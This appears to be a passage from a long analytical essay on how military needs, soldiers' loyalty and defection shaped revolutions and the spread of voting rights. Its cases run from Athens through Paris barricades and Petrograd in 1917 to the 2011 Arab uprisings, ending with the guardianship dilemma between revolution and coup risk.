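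France is the clearest case. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) quotes an estimate that Henri IV gathered no more than 55,000 troops for a campaign in 1610, while his grandson Louis XIV needed nearly 400,000 in the 1690s. Louis XIV depended on far more common soldiers than any French king before him, yet he is the standard example of an absolute monarch.

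### Athens and its rowers

Athens seems to be the theory's best case, since Quigley's democratic age in Greece begins when ordinary men could afford the armour of a hoplite, the heavy infantryman of the period. But another commenter on LessWrong used Athens to argue almost the opposite of what Smith had said. On this view, untrained and interchangeable soldiers have little power because a ruler can replace any who complain, so a weapon that anyone can learn to use in two weeks weakens each person who carries it. Power goes instead to soldiers who are well trained, prosperous enough to organise, and so numerous that only a vote can establish what they want.

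The Athenian navy also fits Orwell's rule poorly. Its main warship, the trireme, was expensive and took practice to row well. The state built the ships and rich citizens paid to maintain them, so by Orwell's rule the trireme should have been a tyrannical weapon. But each ship needed about 170 rowers, so a fleet of a hundred needed about 17,000, and Athens found many of them among its poorer citizens. If the navy did help the poor gain political rights, as Pseudo-Xenophon thought, the number of rowers it needed mattered more than its price.

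Weapons that required many fighters may have helped Athenian democracy, but the same weapons did not produce democracy elsewhere. The Persian king also had triremes, and the Phoenicians and Egyptians who rowed them gained no say in his empire. Sparta had the most admired heavy infantry in Greece and never became a democracy. Even in Athens, only 10 to 20 per cent of residents were citizens, by the LessWrong post's estimate.

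### Railways and the mass army

The claim that weapons determine the number of fighters is the easiest part of the theory to measure. Onorato and colleagues collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concentrated on years of war, which gave them 443 observations, each for one country in one year. They measured mobilisation as army size divided by population, which is close to Andreski's ratio.

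| Century | Average wartime army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Between the seventeenth century and the nineteenth, the average share of the population that great powers sent to war hardly changed, and armies grew mainly because populations did. Yet over the same period muskets replaced pikes and then rifles replaced muskets, and both guns supposedly made the common man indispensable.

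Onorato and colleagues then compared each country with itself over time and looked for jumps after three dates. They chose 1789 for the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms, 1859 for the first major use of railways in a war, and 1970 for the arrival of effective cruise missiles. They found no significant jump after 1789. After 1859, wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population serving in them was about 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, that share fell by roughly the same amount.

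They favour the explanation that railways made it possible to feed larger armies. An army without railways had to live largely off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could supply millions of men in one place. In a more direct test, each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. When the analysis includes track, the jump in army size after 1859 nearly vanishes, but more than half of the jump in the share of the population in the army remains, so railways may not be the full explanation.

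The link between railways and army size could be misleading if governments built more railways because they wanted big armies. Onorato and colleagues offer evidence that governments expecting war usually took control of existing railways rather than laying more track. They also find a smaller link in a wider sample of 60 countries. The result for missiles is much weaker. Few great-power wars have taken place since 1970, and the effect disappears if one leaves out both world wars.

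Even the French Revolution, which Kingston treats as the start of citizens' military importance, looks like a smaller change in these figures. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice as many as at its previous peak in 1747. Because its population had also grown, the army's share of it rose by only about 60 per cent, to 2.7 per cent. The share passed 15 per cent in the First World War.

So the number of soldiers depended heavily on transport, which the theory mostly leaves out. A state that needed many soldiers could also sometimes hire them abroad. Sweden's army in 1632 equalled 19 per cent of its population, the highest figure in the data, but Sweden had hired much of it abroad. In several key battles towards the end of the Thirty Years War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreigners. A king who can hire soldiers elsewhere owes his subjects little for their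 service, though he may tax them heavily to pay for it.

Rulers who did conscript their own people were often autocrats. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, though it exempted many men in practice. Russia did the same in 1874, 32 years before it had a national parliament. Hitler and Stalin later commanded two of the largest armies in history. They could not do without their heavily armed soldiers, but the soldiers' votes had no effect on who ruled.

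### Whether fighting won people the vote

None of this rules out a weaker link. Perhaps governments that call up their citizens must usually give them something in return, even if some dictators do not have to. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested two versions of this idea in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using data from the early nineteenth century onwards.

If the vote is a reward for military service, conscription should lead to votes for men in particular, mostly during wars, when service is most dangerous. If governments extend the vote because they fear armed conscripts, conscription should also bring other democratic reforms, and its effect should be strongest just after a war, when soldiers are coming home and no longer have a foreign enemy to fight. The data covered 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and included 47 extensions of the vote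 to new social classes.

Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription made extensions of the vote more likely, but only in wartime. They found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms. This fits the idea that rulers extended the vote as a reward for military service better than the idea that they did so out of fear, though there were only 47 extensions, and only some of them came during wars. They also found no evidence for the common belief that conscript armies protect democracies from coups.

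*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) offers a model of why a government might reward military service that it can compel. In the model, mass armies are effective only if conscripts are willing to put effort into fighting, and officers can punish desertion much more easily than half-hearted fighting. Vesperoni, in *Democracy and International Conflict*, suggests that an elite may widen the vote to win wars, without soldiers having to bargain for it. Poorer citizens bear less of the tax cost of weapons, so an elite that lets them decide military spending can gain an advantage over foreign rivals. He finds support in the histories of Britain, France and the United States.

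There is also evidence that people can win concessions when governments fear they might rebel. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of voting reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how worried a government should have been. It found strong support for the view that the threat of revolution widened the vote, and some evidence that war did too. It does not show that cheap weapons made people threatening, since news of an uprising in a neighbouring country changes what people expect of one another without changing how well armed they are.

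In Britain, the vote was only loosely tied to military service. Parliament had given most men the vote by 1884, when the army was made up of volunteers. It introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. The 1918 extension looks very much like a reward for military service, but the earlier ones need another explanation.

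### Bargaining power under certain conditions

The theory fails as a law of history. Societies with similar weapons have had very different governments, and the delay between a change in weapons and a change in politics varies too much to support a prediction. But there is a good case for the narrower claim that rulers tend to make concessions when they urgently need a large part of their own population to fight, cannot find substitutes, and cannot get real effort by threats alone.

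Refusal to serve matters much more when the state needs a large share of its fit men. Suppose that one inhabitant in five is a man fit to serve. In 1812 France had 2.7 per cent of its population in the army, or about one fit man in seven, so Napoleon would still have had plenty to choose from if half had refused. In 1918 France had 15 per cent in the army, or three fit men in four, and would have lost at least a third of its soldiers if half of all fit men had refused. This gave the men strong bargaining power if they could act together.

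Frenchmen already had the vote by then, so it could not have been their reward for military service. Governments can reward service in other ways, such as pensions for veterans or higher taxes on the rich. The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy argues that groups differ in how well they can convert military service into rights and other rewards, and he treats the participation ratio as only one of five influences on this.

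This bargain also mainly concerns wars against other states, and a ruler facing his own people may need different weapons. Quigley noticed that a gun can kill a prisoner but cannot make him climb into a vehicle if he refuses. That takes batons, bayonets and people close enough to use them. One of the LessWrong commenters argued similarly that the hard part of an occupation is getting the population to accept the government, which winning battles does not achieve. Another replied that a ruler who lives off mines and machines might not need acceptance. The first answered that nobody can secure a mine against a hostile population without being prepared to kill or expel it. They disagree largely about whether a ruler would be willing to do that.

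The versions of the theory also make conflicting predictions about a cheap weapon that needs almost nobody to operate it. In 1961, Quigley hoped for new weapons "so cheap to obtain and so easy to use" that guerrillas could defeat great powers and democracy would revive (quoted in a chapter on the Independent Institute's website, 1983). Smith fears that cheap autonomous drones would let a few people do as they liked to everyone else. Orwell's rule, which is based on price, supports Quigley's hope, while Andreski's ratio, which is based on how many people a state needs, supports Smith's fear. The ratio better fits the case of the Athenian navy, where price and numbers led to opposite predictions.

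## How crowds lost the ability to defeat armies, 1789 to 1917

Soldiers can bring down a ruler within days by refusing to shoot at a crowd in the capital, while any concessions they may win from him by fighting a foreign enemy take several years. Crowds in Paris and Petrograd forced rulers to give way in 1789, 1830, 1848 and 1917, each time against regular troops with better weapons. Similar crowds lost in June 1848, 1871 and 1905. Fighting explains too little of the crowds' victories to support the view that rebels with muskets had a fair chance until armies acquired modern rifles and machine guns.

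On 14 July 1789 a Parisian crowd took the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison, from a garrison of 114 men. About 98 attackers died, while only one defender was killed during the fighting. The fight turned in the crowd's favour when deserters from the French Guards, a regiment stationed in Paris, arrived with cannon and aimed them at the gate. Several thousand royal troops camped on the other side of the city never moved, largely because their commanders doubted that the men would fight Parisians.

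The table gives commonly cited estimates for this and six later cases. Historians dispute many of the figures.

| Place and date | Troops available | Deaths | What the troops did | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, July 1789 | 114 in the Bastille, several thousand nearby | 98 attackers, 1 defender | Some joined the crowd, most stayed in camp | Crowd |
| Paris, July 1830 | About 12,000 | 500–800 civilians, 150–200 soldiers | Fought, then two regiments changed sides | Crowd |
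| Paris, February 1848 | About 30,000 | About 350 in all | Wavered after the militia withdrew its support | Crowd |
| Paris, June 1848 | About 40,000, plus militia | At least 1,500 rebels, about 900 on the government side | Obeyed | Government |
| Paris, May 1871 | About 130,000 | 6,000–20,000 Parisians, under 1,000 soldiers | Obeyed | Government |
| St Petersburg, January 1905 | About 10,000 | About 130 by the official count | Obeyed | Government |
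| Petrograd, March 1917 | About 160,000 | About 1,400 killed and wounded | Fired on the crowd, then mutinied | Crowd |

### How barricades worked

The typical weapon of a Parisian crowd was the barricade, a wall of paving stones, carts and furniture across a street. *The Insurgent Barricade*, by the sociologist Mark Traugott (2010), documents more than 150 occasions when Europeans built them between the sixteenth century and the end of the nineteenth. The four best-known successes were all in France, in 1588, 1648, 1830 and February 1848.

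A barricade gave some protection from bullets and more from cavalry, but a single one seldom stopped an army for long. Many barricades could split an army into isolated groups. Soldiers would take one, move on to the next, and find that people had rebuilt the first behind them, cutting them off from supplies, orders and retreat. In February 1848 the British ambassador in Paris noted that hardly any orders reached all the troops in time.

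Barricades also brought soldiers close enough to the rebels to talk to them. Traugott recounts that in February 1848 troops halted 25 yards from a barricade and fired a volley into the air. The rebels did the same, and both sides kept firing into the air for a quarter of an hour before the soldiers left to cheers. At other barricades, women brought the soldiers food and asked them not to fire on their sons and husbands.

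Barricades also helped rebels find out who might join them. Builders often made passers-by add a paving stone before letting them through, and whether people hurried to help or refused gave the builders some idea of their chances. Rebels could also put up a barricade and abandon it when troops appeared, having learned at little risk that the neighbourhood would not support them. Traugott thinks the rebels of May 1839 might have avoided a damaging defeat if they had paid attention to the public's indifference.

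### Paris in 1830 and 1848

In July 1830 King Charles X suspended freedom of the press and dissolved a newly elected parliament, and Parisians built barricades across the city. Marshal Marmont, who commanded the troops, sent columns through the streets to clear them. The writer Chateaubriand thought this plan needed 30,000 men, far more than Marmont had. By Traugott's account, the rebels never beat Marmont's main force in combat. But Marmont had to leave small detachments behind to keep the streets open, and the rebels won many of these over. On the third day two regiments changed sides and the rest of the army left Paris.

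Commanders made much the same mistake in February 1848, scattering their troops over the whole city to confront barricade builders wherever they appeared. The National Guard, a part-time militia of mostly middle-class citizens, would not defend the government. King Louis-Philippe dismissed his chief minister, but soldiers then killed about fifty people on a boulevard, and the king abdicated the next day.

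Four months later, workers in eastern Paris rose against the new republic after it moved to close a public employment scheme. General Louis-Eugène Cavaignac let them build barricades while he gathered his forces. When members of the assembly demanded to know why, he answered, "I am not going to disperse my troops", and said he would shoot himself if the rebels disarmed even one of his companies. He then attacked the rebel districts with infantry and artillery, while trains brought in National Guards from the provinces. The fighting lasted four days.

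February and June 1848 come close to an experiment, because the weapons and streets can hardly have changed in four months. Cavaignac's method had a precedent in 1827, when the authorities let a smaller rising grow before crushing it. Their opponents accused them of deliberately encouraging it, and Traugott suggests that this embarrassment may explain why commanders moved so early in 1830. Governments won when they concentrated their troops, in 1827 and June 1848, and lost when they dispersed them, in 1830 and February 1848.

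Four cases are too few to prove that the tactic was decisive, and politics had changed too. In June much of the National Guard fought for the government, which now answered to an assembly elected by universal male suffrage. But generals concluded that they should keep soldiers away from the crowd. In 1849 Marshal Bugeaud, the new commander in Lyon, ordered his officers to stop rioters 200 yards away and to fire at once if they came closer. He allowed only the commanding general to negotiate, and told officers to treat women and children in the crowd as the enemy's vanguard.

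Crowds sometimes won by fighting. In Brussels in September 1830, a few dozen Belgians at one barricade held off 800 Dutch infantry, 300 cavalry and four cannon, while people in the surrounding houses threw down paving stones and scrap metal. The Dutch army left the city after four days, though Belgian soldiers were also deserting it in large numbers. In Lyon in November 1831, silk workers, many of them led by veterans of Napoleon's wars, drove out the garrison. But a crowd that beat the local soldiers still faced the rest of the army, and the government retook Lyon within two weeks with about 20,000 troops.

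### The Commune and Engels's argument

The Paris Commune of 1871, a revolutionary city government, arose after soldiers disobeyed their orders, and an obedient army later defeated it. On 18 March the head of the French government, Adolphe Thiers, sent troops to seize cannon belonging to the National Guard. Women and children mingled with the soldiers, and a general later testified that this had made two regiments refuse orders. Thiers withdrew the army to Versailles and rebuilt it there with men from the provinces and prisoners of war released by Germany, out of reach of Parisians trying to win them over. In the last week of May it retook the city, where barricades delayed it but could not stop it. At one barricade, a hundred defenders held up two regiments and their artillery for two hours.

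Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, had been an inspector of barricades during a German rising in 1849. In his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, he explained why he now considered fighting at barricades largely outdated. He thought rebels had hardly ever beaten an army as one army beats another, and had seldom expected to. Even in its best years, he wrote, the barricade had "more of a moral than a material effect". It gave soldiers time to waver. The rebels won if the soldiers wavered before the barricade fell, and otherwise lost.

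Engels then listed what had changed since 1848. By his figures, the army rifle of 1895 shot four times as far as the old musket, ten times as fast and ten times as accurately. A crowd advancing on a line of soldiers would therefore be within range for four times as long and face forty times as many shots, before allowing for better aim. The real advantage was smaller, because streets seldom give soldiers such a long, clear view, but even a fraction of it meant that a company could do work that had once taken a regiment.

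Rebels could not easily catch up. In 1848 boys behind the barricades cast bullets from lead. By 1895 each type of rifle took its own factory-made cartridge, so a captured rifle was useless without the right ammunition.

Engels thought a single modern shell could demolish the best barricade. Traugott dates the threat from artillery earlier. Commanders mostly kept cannon for foreign wars until July 1830, then routinely used them against barricades. Rebels responded by building barricades in a V shape, so that a cannonball pressed the stones more tightly together, or by placing several in a row with gaps for retreat. These designs delayed a determined army but did not stop it.

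Engels estimated that railways could more than double a city's garrison in 24 hours and turn it into a huge army in 48. Railways also let a government replace soldiers who had lived for years among the crowd with men from another province. The telegraph let it send for them before a rising had spread, although someone still had to deliver the telegram. In March 1871 a telegraph office in northern Paris suspended deliveries after people at the barricades made its messenger carry paving stones before they would let him pass.

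Wide streets probably mattered less than people often suppose. Engels believed that the long, straight avenues of the newer districts suited modern guns perfectly, but rebels blocked broad boulevards both before and after Baron Haussmann rebuilt central Paris in the 1850s and 1860s. Traugott finds little evidence for the common belief that Haussmann rebuilt it to prevent revolts. He thinks the larger effect came from moving much of the rebellious working class to the edge of the city.

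Professional police made the most difference before a revolt began. Paris acquired uniformed street police in 1829, the same year London founded its Metropolitan Police, and both forces later grew. They were far too few to hold a whole city, but they could break up a small gathering without the army, so soldiers and crowds had fewer chances to meet.

Most of these changes came too late to explain the defeat of June 1848. Cavaignac's men carried muzzle-loading muskets, and Haussmann had not yet begun rebuilding Paris. Engels wrote that the rebels' prospects were already poor by 1849 because the middle classes had sided with the governments, soldiers now saw plunderers behind the barricades rather than "the people", and officers had learned to go round them through gardens and houses. In his account, the new weapons then made a bad position much worse.

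He also had a political reason to discourage street fighting. Germany's Social Democrats were winning more than a quarter of the vote, and Engels feared that the government would provoke them into a battle they were sure to lose. He still expected street fighting, but late in a revolution rather than at its start, and with larger numbers who would attack instead of waiting behind barricades. The versions printed in 1895 left out several of his more militant phrases, including one about keeping the party's forces intact "until the decisive day". In an 1892 letter quoted by Barker (2014), Engels had written that resistance was madness if the military fought. Barker takes this to mean that revolutionaries would have to encourage mutiny.

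### St Petersburg in 1905 and Petrograd in 1917

Events in Russia tested Engels's argument twice. On 22 January 1905 a priest, Georgy Gapon, led many thousands of unarmed workers through St Petersburg to present a petition to Tsar Nicholas II. Some carried icons and portraits of the tsar. Troops shot at them in several places, and the crowd scattered. The massacre set off a year of strikes and mutinies, but enough soldiers in the capital kept obeying orders for the government to survive.

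Moscow's rebels built barricades in December. The authorities did not trust the local garrison and kept much of it in barracks. Railway workers were on strike nearly everywhere, but the line from St Petersburg was still running, and the government used it to bring in a regiment of guards, who put down the rising with artillery. About a thousand people died. The railway helped the government as Engels had predicted, but only because the workers on that line had not joined the strike.

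By 1917 the Russian army had more firepower than ever. A machine gun could fire about 600 rounds a minute, as many as several dozen riflemen. Strikes and bread protests began in the capital, Petrograd (formerly St Petersburg), on 8 March. The city had about 3,500 police for well over two million people, or roughly 1.5 per 1,000, a normal ratio for a peaceful city but far too few for a general revolt. So the tsar ordered the army to end the disorder, and on Sunday 11 March soldiers killed dozens of people.

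On Monday morning a unit that had fired on the crowd the day before mutinied and went to fetch other regiments. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined by evening, and machine-gun regiments stationed outside the city soon marched in to support them. Nicholas sent a general with troops by rail, but railway staff and officials who sided with the revolution obstructed them, and they turned back without fighting. Nicholas abdicated on 15 March. Mike Haynes, writing in Gonzalez and Barekat's *Arms and the People* (2013), argues that the mutiny turned the demonstrations into a revolution.

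The machine guns had protected the tsar only as long as their crews obeyed him. The Bolsheviks' seizure of power that autumn needed even less fighting. Barker, following Leon Trotsky's history, notes that there were no great street battles in Petrograd because the regiments had already sided with the Bolsheviks, many after debates and votes.

### Chorley's thesis and Russell's comparison

The British writer Katharine Chorley turned this pattern into a general thesis in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), which the sociologist Jeff Goodwin (2015), in *Armies and the Art of Revolution Revisited*, calls a neglected classic. As Traugott summarises it, no popular rising can succeed against trained troops who oppose it energetically and whose morale is intact. Chorley argued that three conditions affected morale. The most important was whether the officers were divided, since united officers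 can usually get their men to obey. If the officers wavered, the men's terms of service mattered, above all short enlistments and neglected grievances. The third condition was how well commanders could keep ordinary soldiers away from the population. Rebels can do little about the first two during a crisis, so they put most of their effort into reaching the soldiers.

A reviewer of Chorley's book in The Spectator pointed out in 1944 that she drew her cases from histories written by other people. The reviewer also stated the thesis more mildly, saying that the armed forces' conduct "generally" decides a revolution.

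Three decades later, the sociologist Diana Russell took a more systematic approach in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), comparing seven mass rebellions that succeeded with seven that failed.

| Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|
| Mexico 1911 | Cuba 1912 |
| Albania 1924 | Italy 1914 |
| Afghanistan 1929 | Honduras 1933 |
| Brazil 1930 | Austria 1934 |
| China 1949 | Spain 1934 |
| Bolivia 1952 | Colombia 1948 |
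| Cuba 1959 | Burma 1953 |

According to Tófalvi's *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (2013), Russell concluded that governments defeated rebellions when the army and police held together and the government used them effectively. Two of the failed rebellions look much like June 1848. In Vienna in February 1934, the Austrian army shelled housing blocks that socialist militiamen were defending. In Asturias that October, the Spanish government sent troops from its Moroccan colony against striking miners.

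The result of such a test depends on how disloyalty is measured. Tófalvi grades it from noncompliance, where soldiers fail to carry out orders, through active sabotage and desertion, to sedition, where they try to bring down the government. The number of soldiers who disobey and how early they do so also matter. Widespread disloyalty in an army that falls apart in the last week of a lost war is weak evidence that disloyalty decided the war.

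Seven successes are also too few to establish a law, even if all of them involved disloyalty. If one successful rebellion in five happened without disloyalty, a random sample of seven successes would still contain no such case about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

### Is disloyalty necessary, or does it only help?

Writers on revolutions tend to move between a weaker claim, that revolutions are more likely to succeed when soldiers disobey, and a stronger one, that they cannot succeed otherwise. The Paris and Petrograd cases support the weaker claim well. Bou Nassif's *Endgames*, a study of the Arab uprisings of 2011, comes close to the stronger claim, calling it an axiom that an autocracy cannot become a democracy while its armed forces remain cohesive and loyal. Barany's *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013) makes both claims, saying first that revolutions "seldom"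 succeed without the support of the security forces and then that the army's support or neutrality is a necessary condition.

Brussels and Lyon count against the strong claim, at least for single cities. Guerrilla armies are a separate problem for it because they may beat a government's forces over several years. February 1848 poses a different problem. The veteran conspirator Auguste Blanqui believed that the rebels won only because Louis-Philippe was passive, and if he was right, the army might have obeyed a firmer king. Chorley's wording allows for this, since it applies only to troops who oppose the rising energetically. But a claim with enough conditions becomes hard to refute, and hardly anyone would deny that a loyal, united, well-led and fully used army will nearly always defeat a crowd.

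The evidence suggests that urban crowds without an army of their own almost never overthrew a government that had enough reliable troops and was willing to use them. These two conditions are hard to separate, because a ruler who suspects that the troops will disobey may decide not to use them.

It is also unclear whether soldiers' disloyalty comes before the crowd's victory or after it. Soldiers have good reason to leave a losing side, just as officers in a coup tend to back the side they expect to win. In July 1830 the two regiments changed sides only after the army had failed for two days to clear the streets. In Petrograd the mutiny followed four days in which the crowds grew and kept coming back after soldiers had shot at them. In both cases the crowd's persistence helped cause the disloyalty that then brought it victory.

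The Commune is the best evidence that soldiers' disloyalty also has an effect of its own. In March 1871 a largely unarmed crowd defeated the army within a day because soldiers would not fire. By May the city was much stronger, with its own government, hundreds of cannon and time to prepare, yet it lost to soldiers who obeyed. The army had grown a great deal by then, which explains some of the difference, but a lack of troops was not why it lost in March.

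Rebels understood that they needed soldiers to defect in order to win, and that soldiers were more likely to defect if the rebels seemed to be winning. During the Paris rising of June 1832, the republican editor Armand Carrel asked people in the street whether any regiment was on their side. Told that all of them were, he replied, "That's too many. I just want one!" Republican leaders then approached a retired general, Marshal Clausel, who would not join them unless they could promise him a regiment. Their spokesman answered that if they had a regiment they would not need him. The army crushed the rising the next day.

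## Why soldiers refuse to fire, and how rulers guard against their own armies

A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd will probably be court-martialed if he acts alone, but if his whole regiment refuses with him, the government may fall before it can try anyone. Soldiers also have other reasons to spare a crowd, including sympathy, conscience and unpaid wages, but whether a soldier acts on them depends largely on what he expects the others to do.

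### What a soldier weighs

Sympathy depends partly on who the soldiers are. Conscripts serve for a year or two, often come from the same families as the protesters, and will soon go home to them. Career soldiers have a livelihood to protect. Tófalvi therefore expects volunteers to be more loyal than conscripts. Tófalvi also expects more loyalty when the ruler recruits soldiers from a favoured group or from abroad, because they have few ties to the rest of society.

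A soldier may have no sympathy for the protesters' cause and still not want to kill them. If he quietly avoids it by aiming high or reporting sick, the government loses one soldier and can replace him. An open refusal does far more damage, because the crowd learns that it is safer than it thought and other soldiers learn that they would not be the first to refuse.

Soldiers also have grievances over pay and rank. Officers resent a ruler who promotes his cousins over them or gives the best equipment to a rival force. Tófalvi cites Mark Beissinger's work on the "colour revolutions", a wave of protest movements in former communist countries in the early 2000s. Rulers had been on bad terms with their armed forces in the four countries where protesters won (Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan) and on good terms with them in the three where protesters lost (Belarus, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan).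 But seven countries is a small sample, and a ruler may fall out with his generals because he is already losing power.

A small example shows how these motives combine. Suppose that a soldier who refuses to shoot loses 10 if the government survives and punishes him, and nothing if it falls. If he obeys, he loses 5 if the government falls, since the new rulers may put him on trial. He also loses k in either case, for having shot at people he did not want to harm. If he puts the chance of the government falling at q, he does better to refuse when

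5q + k > 10(1 − q)

which means when q is above (10 − k)/15. A soldier with no scruples (k = 0) refuses only if he thinks the government has more than a two-thirds chance of falling. If k is 4, anything above 40 per cent is enough. If his pay is also months late, so that he hardly minds losing his job and punishment costs him 7 rather than 10, the threshold drops to 25 per cent.

Only a soldier with very strong scruples will refuse to fire regardless of what he expects to happen. The others decide based on how many of their fellow soldiers they expect to refuse. A company can therefore go from obedience to general refusal within hours, even if none of its men has changed his mind about the government. Soldiers' guesses about what others will do also decide many coups.

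Rulers have good reason to keep soldiers from finding out what their comrades think. When Bangladesh's junior officers told their army chief that they did not want to shoot, each of them learned that others felt the same. The chief learned that an order to fire might split the army, and a general whose men openly disobey him has lost most of his power. This may help explain why he and his generals had decided not to fire by the time the crowd arrived. In Madagascar, the CAPSAT unit joined the demonstrators as a group, which gave each soldier some protection, and the rest of the army could see this.

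Soldiers have more reason to stay loyal when the government's opponents are armed. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) argues that soldiers under attack stick together, and that those who surrender to rebels risk torture or death. In the example, k falls to about zero because the soldier is now defending himself. If he would also lose 3 by deserting even when the rebels win, he stays loyal unless he thinks the government has more than an 83 per cent chance of falling.

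### Six Arab armies in 2011

In early 2011 protesters in several Arab states rose against their rulers, and their armies responded very differently. In *Comparing the Arab Revolts*, Barany (2011) sorted the six states with significant bloodshed by what the regular army did. The table's last column includes later events.

| Country | What the army did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Backed the revolt | Fled in January 2011 |
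| Egypt | Backed the revolt | Resigned in February 2011 |
| Libya | Split | Died at rebel hands in October 2011, after a civil war |
| Yemen | Split | Agreed in November 2011 to hand over power |
| Syria | Fired on the protesters | Stayed until December 2024, through a long civil war |
| Bahrain | Fired on the protesters | Stayed |

The match is close, though the categories are broad. Egypt's generals backed the revolt by taking power themselves, so it was partly a coup. In Libya, NATO aircraft bombed the ruler's forces for months, so the split in the army was not the only reason he fell. In Syria, most officers stayed loyal, but many conscripts deserted.

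Barany's grouping explains the outcomes but not why the armies differed, which depended largely on how each ruler had built his forces. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had filled its army with Sunnis, some of them from abroad, while most of the protesters were Shia. In Syria, members of the president's Alawite religious minority held the key commands. In Libya and Yemen, the rulers' relatives commanded the best-equipped units, which mostly stayed loyal while others broke away. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt had more reason to think they could outlast their presidents. Bou Nassif likewise argues that earlier measures against coups shaped how officers behaved in 2011.

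In *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why*, Barany claims that someone who knows enough about an army can often guess well how it will respond, and sometimes predict it confidently. The relevant facts include how united the army is, how the government has treated it, and how large and varied the crowds are. His claim seems reasonable for Bahrain, but it is harder to believe of an army like Bangladesh's, whose commanders were still promising to hold the capital the evening before they let the crowd through.

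### Defection in the campaign data

Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Campaigns that were mainly nonviolent achieved their aims 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. The researchers also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders and not ordinary desertion.

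They found that defection multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by about 46. If campaigns without defections succeeded as often as they failed, defection would raise the success rate from 50 to 98 per cent, leaving partial successes aside. The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on 94 campaigns. E-International Relations' review of their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports a 60 per cent increase in the probability, rather than the odds, of success. Among violent campaigns, defection had no significant effect.

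Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but their direct test did not confirm this. The odds of defection were about one and a half times as high for nonviolent campaigns, a difference that could well be due to chance. So unarmed crowds seem to win more often, and to gain more when soldiers defect, but it is less clear that they are more likely to cause defections.

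Security forces defected in only about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. This seems to contradict Lenin and Andreski, whom Barany quotes as saying that no revolt can succeed without at least part of the armed forces. But some governments give way without ordering their troops to shoot, as several did in Eastern Europe in 1989, so the soldiers have no order to disobey. Counts of open defection miss these cases, even though the governments may have given way because they expected their soldiers to refuse.

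Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge two other weaknesses in the data. The data record each campaign once, at its peak, so they cannot show whether soldiers defected before or after the campaign was clearly winning. They also leave out nonviolent movements that the police crushed before anyone noticed them, which probably makes nonviolence look more successful than it is.

Success has since become much rarer. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) found that 65 per cent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, though this is a narrower group.

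Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. In the 1990s the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, but after 2010 it involved only 1.3 per cent. Organisers can now gather crowds quickly through social media, but they rely too much on marches and too little on strikes, and the police can watch them online. More than half of recent nonviolent movements also had a violent fringe, compared with about a third before 2010.

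Each of these changes should make soldiers less likely to defect. A smaller crowd contains fewer of their relatives and looks less likely to win, and soldiers find it easier to shoot at a crowd if a few people in it throw petrol bombs. But Chenoweth gives no figures on whether soldiers defected less often. Chenoweth also considers changes in governments less important than changes in the movements, but the two are hard to separate. Crowds may be smaller because the police arrest organisers earlier, and Chenoweth notes that governments send agents into movements to provoke violence. People also launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the decade before, and the additional ones may have had poorer prospects from the start.

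Iran is a recent case in which the security forces largely stayed loyal. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in Tehran in late December 2025 and spread across the country, and in January 2026 the security forces shot large numbers of protesters. No major unit changed sides. Besides the regular army, Iran's rulers have the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force they founded in 1979 because they distrusted the army they had inherited from the shah. The Guards also command a militia, the Basij. Many members of the Guards and the Basij owe their careers to the present system and could expect revenge if it fell, so they have little to gain by refusing to fire, even when they think the government is in danger.

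### The guardianship dilemma

A guard that will reliably shoot at crowds protects a ruler from revolution, but its commander may use it to seize power. This is the guardianship dilemma, in which any force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) quotes an early version from Machiavelli, who warned princes that a mercenary captain would either pursue his own ambitions, if he was able, or ruin them through incompetence. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

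An invented example shows the trade-off. Let g be the strength of the guard, from 0 for no guard to 1 for the strongest the ruler could build. Suppose the risk of losing power to a revolution is 0.3(1 − g) and the risk of losing it to a coup is 0.2g². The coup risk grows slowly at first, because a weak guard could hardly seize the palace, and faster as the guard becomes stronger than everyone else.

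| Guard strength | Risk of revolution | Risk of coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 11.25% | 18.75% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

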